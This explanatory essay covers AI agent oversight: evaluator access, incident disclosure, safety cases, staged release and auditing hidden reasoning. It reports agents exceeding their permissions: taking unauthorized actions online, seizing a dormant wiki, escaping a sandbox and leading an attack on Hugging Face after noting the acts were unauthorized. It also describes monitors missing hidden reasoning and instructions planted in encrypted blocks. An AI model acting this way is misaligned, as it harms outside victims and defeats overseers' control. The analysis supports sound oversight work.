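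Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, under terms that limit what the public will learn, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

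Testing also carries risks. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic's August plans include new rules for outside testers.

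Incident reports let victims change their passwords, check for damage and warn their customers. OpenAI has admitted some incidents only after others made them public, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. Its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and officials who knew decided not to disclose it. OpenAI later said it hadn't considered this a security incident.

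On September 16, OpenAI introduced a framework for disclosing misalignment incidents, along with six reports on cases dating back to October 2025. Under the framework, researchers report misbehavior to senior safety staff, who decide whether to investigate, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI acknowledged that the industry has no common standard for what developers should disclose. By early October, it had notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

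A reporting rule should therefore be based on what happened to the victim. If an agent takes over an abandoned wiki, the owner has the same reason to know whether the developer classifies the event as a breach, a case of misalignment or a curiosity.

### Fixed rules and safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case has to justify a particular system, whereas a fixed rule, such as "no agent may hold a production credential for more than an hour", applies to everyone. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies safety cases to decisions about developing a model as well as deploying it.

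For the booking company's third assistant, the top claim might be that the assistant can't permanently destroy patients' records. Supporting claims would be that its credentials don't allow deletion, that an isolated backup exists, and that staff have restored the service from it. Each needs evidence, and a critic can challenge the argument's weakest point, perhaps by asking whether the assistant could alter the backup.

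OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposes making a safety case before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the case has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. A colleague from another team writes a dissenting report, and the training team must respond to it. Senior leaders, including the head of security and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If a new flaw undermines the case, the company must be ready to pause every run that relied on it and should tell affected outsiders as soon as possible.

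These are good provisions, particularly the dissenting report, because people who want to start a training run tend to find their own arguments persuasive. But the reviewers all work for OpenAI. The company calls rigorous safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will struggle to match those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines also cover only training, not whether the booking company should hand over its database.

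*Path to Astra* explains why OpenAI thought GPT-6 Astra was safe enough to release, and covers both malicious users and the model acting without authorization. In one test based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of runs without production safeguards, while Astra never did.

A score of zero is reassuring only if OpenAI did many runs, because even a rare failure would matter to a customer whose agents perform thousands of tasks. Astra also refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's collection of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help. OpenAI has filters behind these refusals, and it needs them because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one past the model. Attempts aren't really independent, so the 59% is only illustrative.

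Anthropic's August post focuses on fixing containment, monitoring and the models. The company moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security and planned an independent review with METR.

Government guidance is broader. The main security catalog of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), written for computer systems in general, has long included least privilege, audit logs and incident reporting. In 2025 NIST proposed adapting it to AI, including single agents and groups of agents. The UK AI Security Institute comes closer to a safety case in its 2025 principles for safeguards against misuse, where it asks developers to state what their safeguards must prevent, collect evidence and justify why that evidence is enough. Anthropic says testing by the institute and its US counterpart has materially improved the security of Anthropic's systems.

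| Guidance | What it applies to | Kind of requirement | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Path to Astra* | Release of one model | Tests, safeguards and limited access | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's safety-case guidelines | Reinforcement learning | A written argument that leaders can veto | OpenAI, with access for auditors |
| Anthropic's August post | Training and testing | Repairs to containment and monitoring | Anthropic, with a planned METR review |
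| NIST's catalog | Computer systems in general | A list of controls | The organization that uses it |
| UK institute's principles | Safeguards against misuse | Evidence that safeguards are enough | Mainly the developer |

Fixed rules are easy to check, and a small company can follow them without employing a safety researcher. They also still apply when a developer is in a hurry. But an agent can find a route that no rule mentions. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that its agents escaped from in July, so the sandbox might well have passed a checklist.

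A safety case should do better because it has to consider the whole arrangement, but it is only as reliable as its evidence. If Anthropic had written one for its models in the spring, it could have cited the audit that found nothing seriously wrong. The booking company should probably follow fixed rules for all three assistants and require a safety case only for the third. Even a good safety case shouldn't excuse anyone from a basic rule, such as keeping a backup that the agent can't touch.

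### Releasing powerful systems in stages

Staged release lets a developer collect evidence before many people depend on a system. OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during research, when it is least sure how a model will behave. It shifts toward alignment and system controls as employees, and then the public, get access.

OpenAI also released the general version of Astra with strict limits on cyber requests and gave the most advanced functions to a small group of testers. It planned to use a program called Daybreak Blue to extend these functions to people who defend computer systems.

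OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited use by employees revealed failures that earlier tests had missed in a long-running model. The company paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access. The booking company could also grant access gradually, first giving its third assistant a copy of the database with invented patients, then read access to a few real records, and later permission to change them.

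But a small first stage isn't necessarily safe. The model that led the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Early development needs its own strong protections, especially when developers switch off safeguards to measure what a model can do.

### Usefulness and cost

These requirements slow work down. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Its stricter research environments also caused significant costs and delays. The company warns that Astra's checks may pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and defensive security work. ChatGPT users may be able to review a paused action, but a task that runs through the API stops.

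For the booking company, stopping a task could leave a repair to a live system half finished. Limiting an agent's access also makes it less useful, since it may be unable to find out why bookings are failing if it can't see the live database. The company could let it read live error messages with the patients' names removed, which would keep most of the benefit of full access.

Strict access requirements are easiest to justify where the harm would be permanent. A patient whose medical history leaks can't regain that privacy. A mistaken change to draft code takes an hour to fix, so requiring constant approval would waste more time than it saved. Developers face a similar choice on a larger scale when they decide whether to pause, and competition makes it harder because a company that pauses alone may lose customers to one that doesn't.

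### Checking an agent whose reasoning is hidden

A customer's checks are weaker than the provider's because only the provider can read the raw reasoning. Several of the July agents wrote that their actions were probably unauthorized and then went ahead anyway. OpenAI's monitors can look for such statements, but a customer who watches only the tool calls might see a login with a valid password, followed by a download.

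Hidden reasoning also makes human approval a weaker safeguard. When Astra's monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, it may be reacting to something in the reasoning, but the user who has to approve the action can't read it, and a summary may omit the worrying sentence. The encrypted blocks in a saved session can also be a risk, since researchers used them to plant instructions that customers couldn't see.

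A provider could help customers without publishing all of a model's raw reasoning. It could tell the customer what kind of concern caused the alert and which planned action it relates to, or let the customer's auditor read the reasoning from one disputed session. Customers should also check the agent's actions with software the model can't change. The booking company could then detect and block an attempt to send 4,000 patient records to an unfamiliar address without seeing the agent's reasoning.

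Providers may also lose their advantage. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. This is another reason to limit what an agent can do, regardless of how much anyone can learn from its reasoning.

### Who should decide

The developer knows the model best and should decide whether it is ready for use outside the company. But the developer also earns money from releasing it. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, argues that the company's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its practices, and it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

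The customer should decide how much access to grant, because it knows what its data is worth and what it could not recover. A clinic can judge the harm from a leaked diagnosis better than OpenAI can, but it can't judge how likely the model is to cause a leak, and few clinics could run a serious test. They need an auditor who can examine the model, the monitors and some of the hidden reasoning, and report to people who can't examine these themselves. Having an auditor is better than having none, even if the developer pays the auditor and can redact its reports.

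None of this would have helped Hugging Face, which had no say in whether OpenAI ran the test that led to the attack. The same is true of the people whose files were on the Medicare portal. Developers and customers can accept a risk for themselves, but not for outsiders. This is the strongest reason for a regulator to set minimum rules on containment and notifying victims, and to have the power to stop a system when its developer won't.

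Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a joint standards body by early 2027. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want shared limits on capability, and developers would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before exceeding a limit. OpenAI's proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents involving a loss of control.
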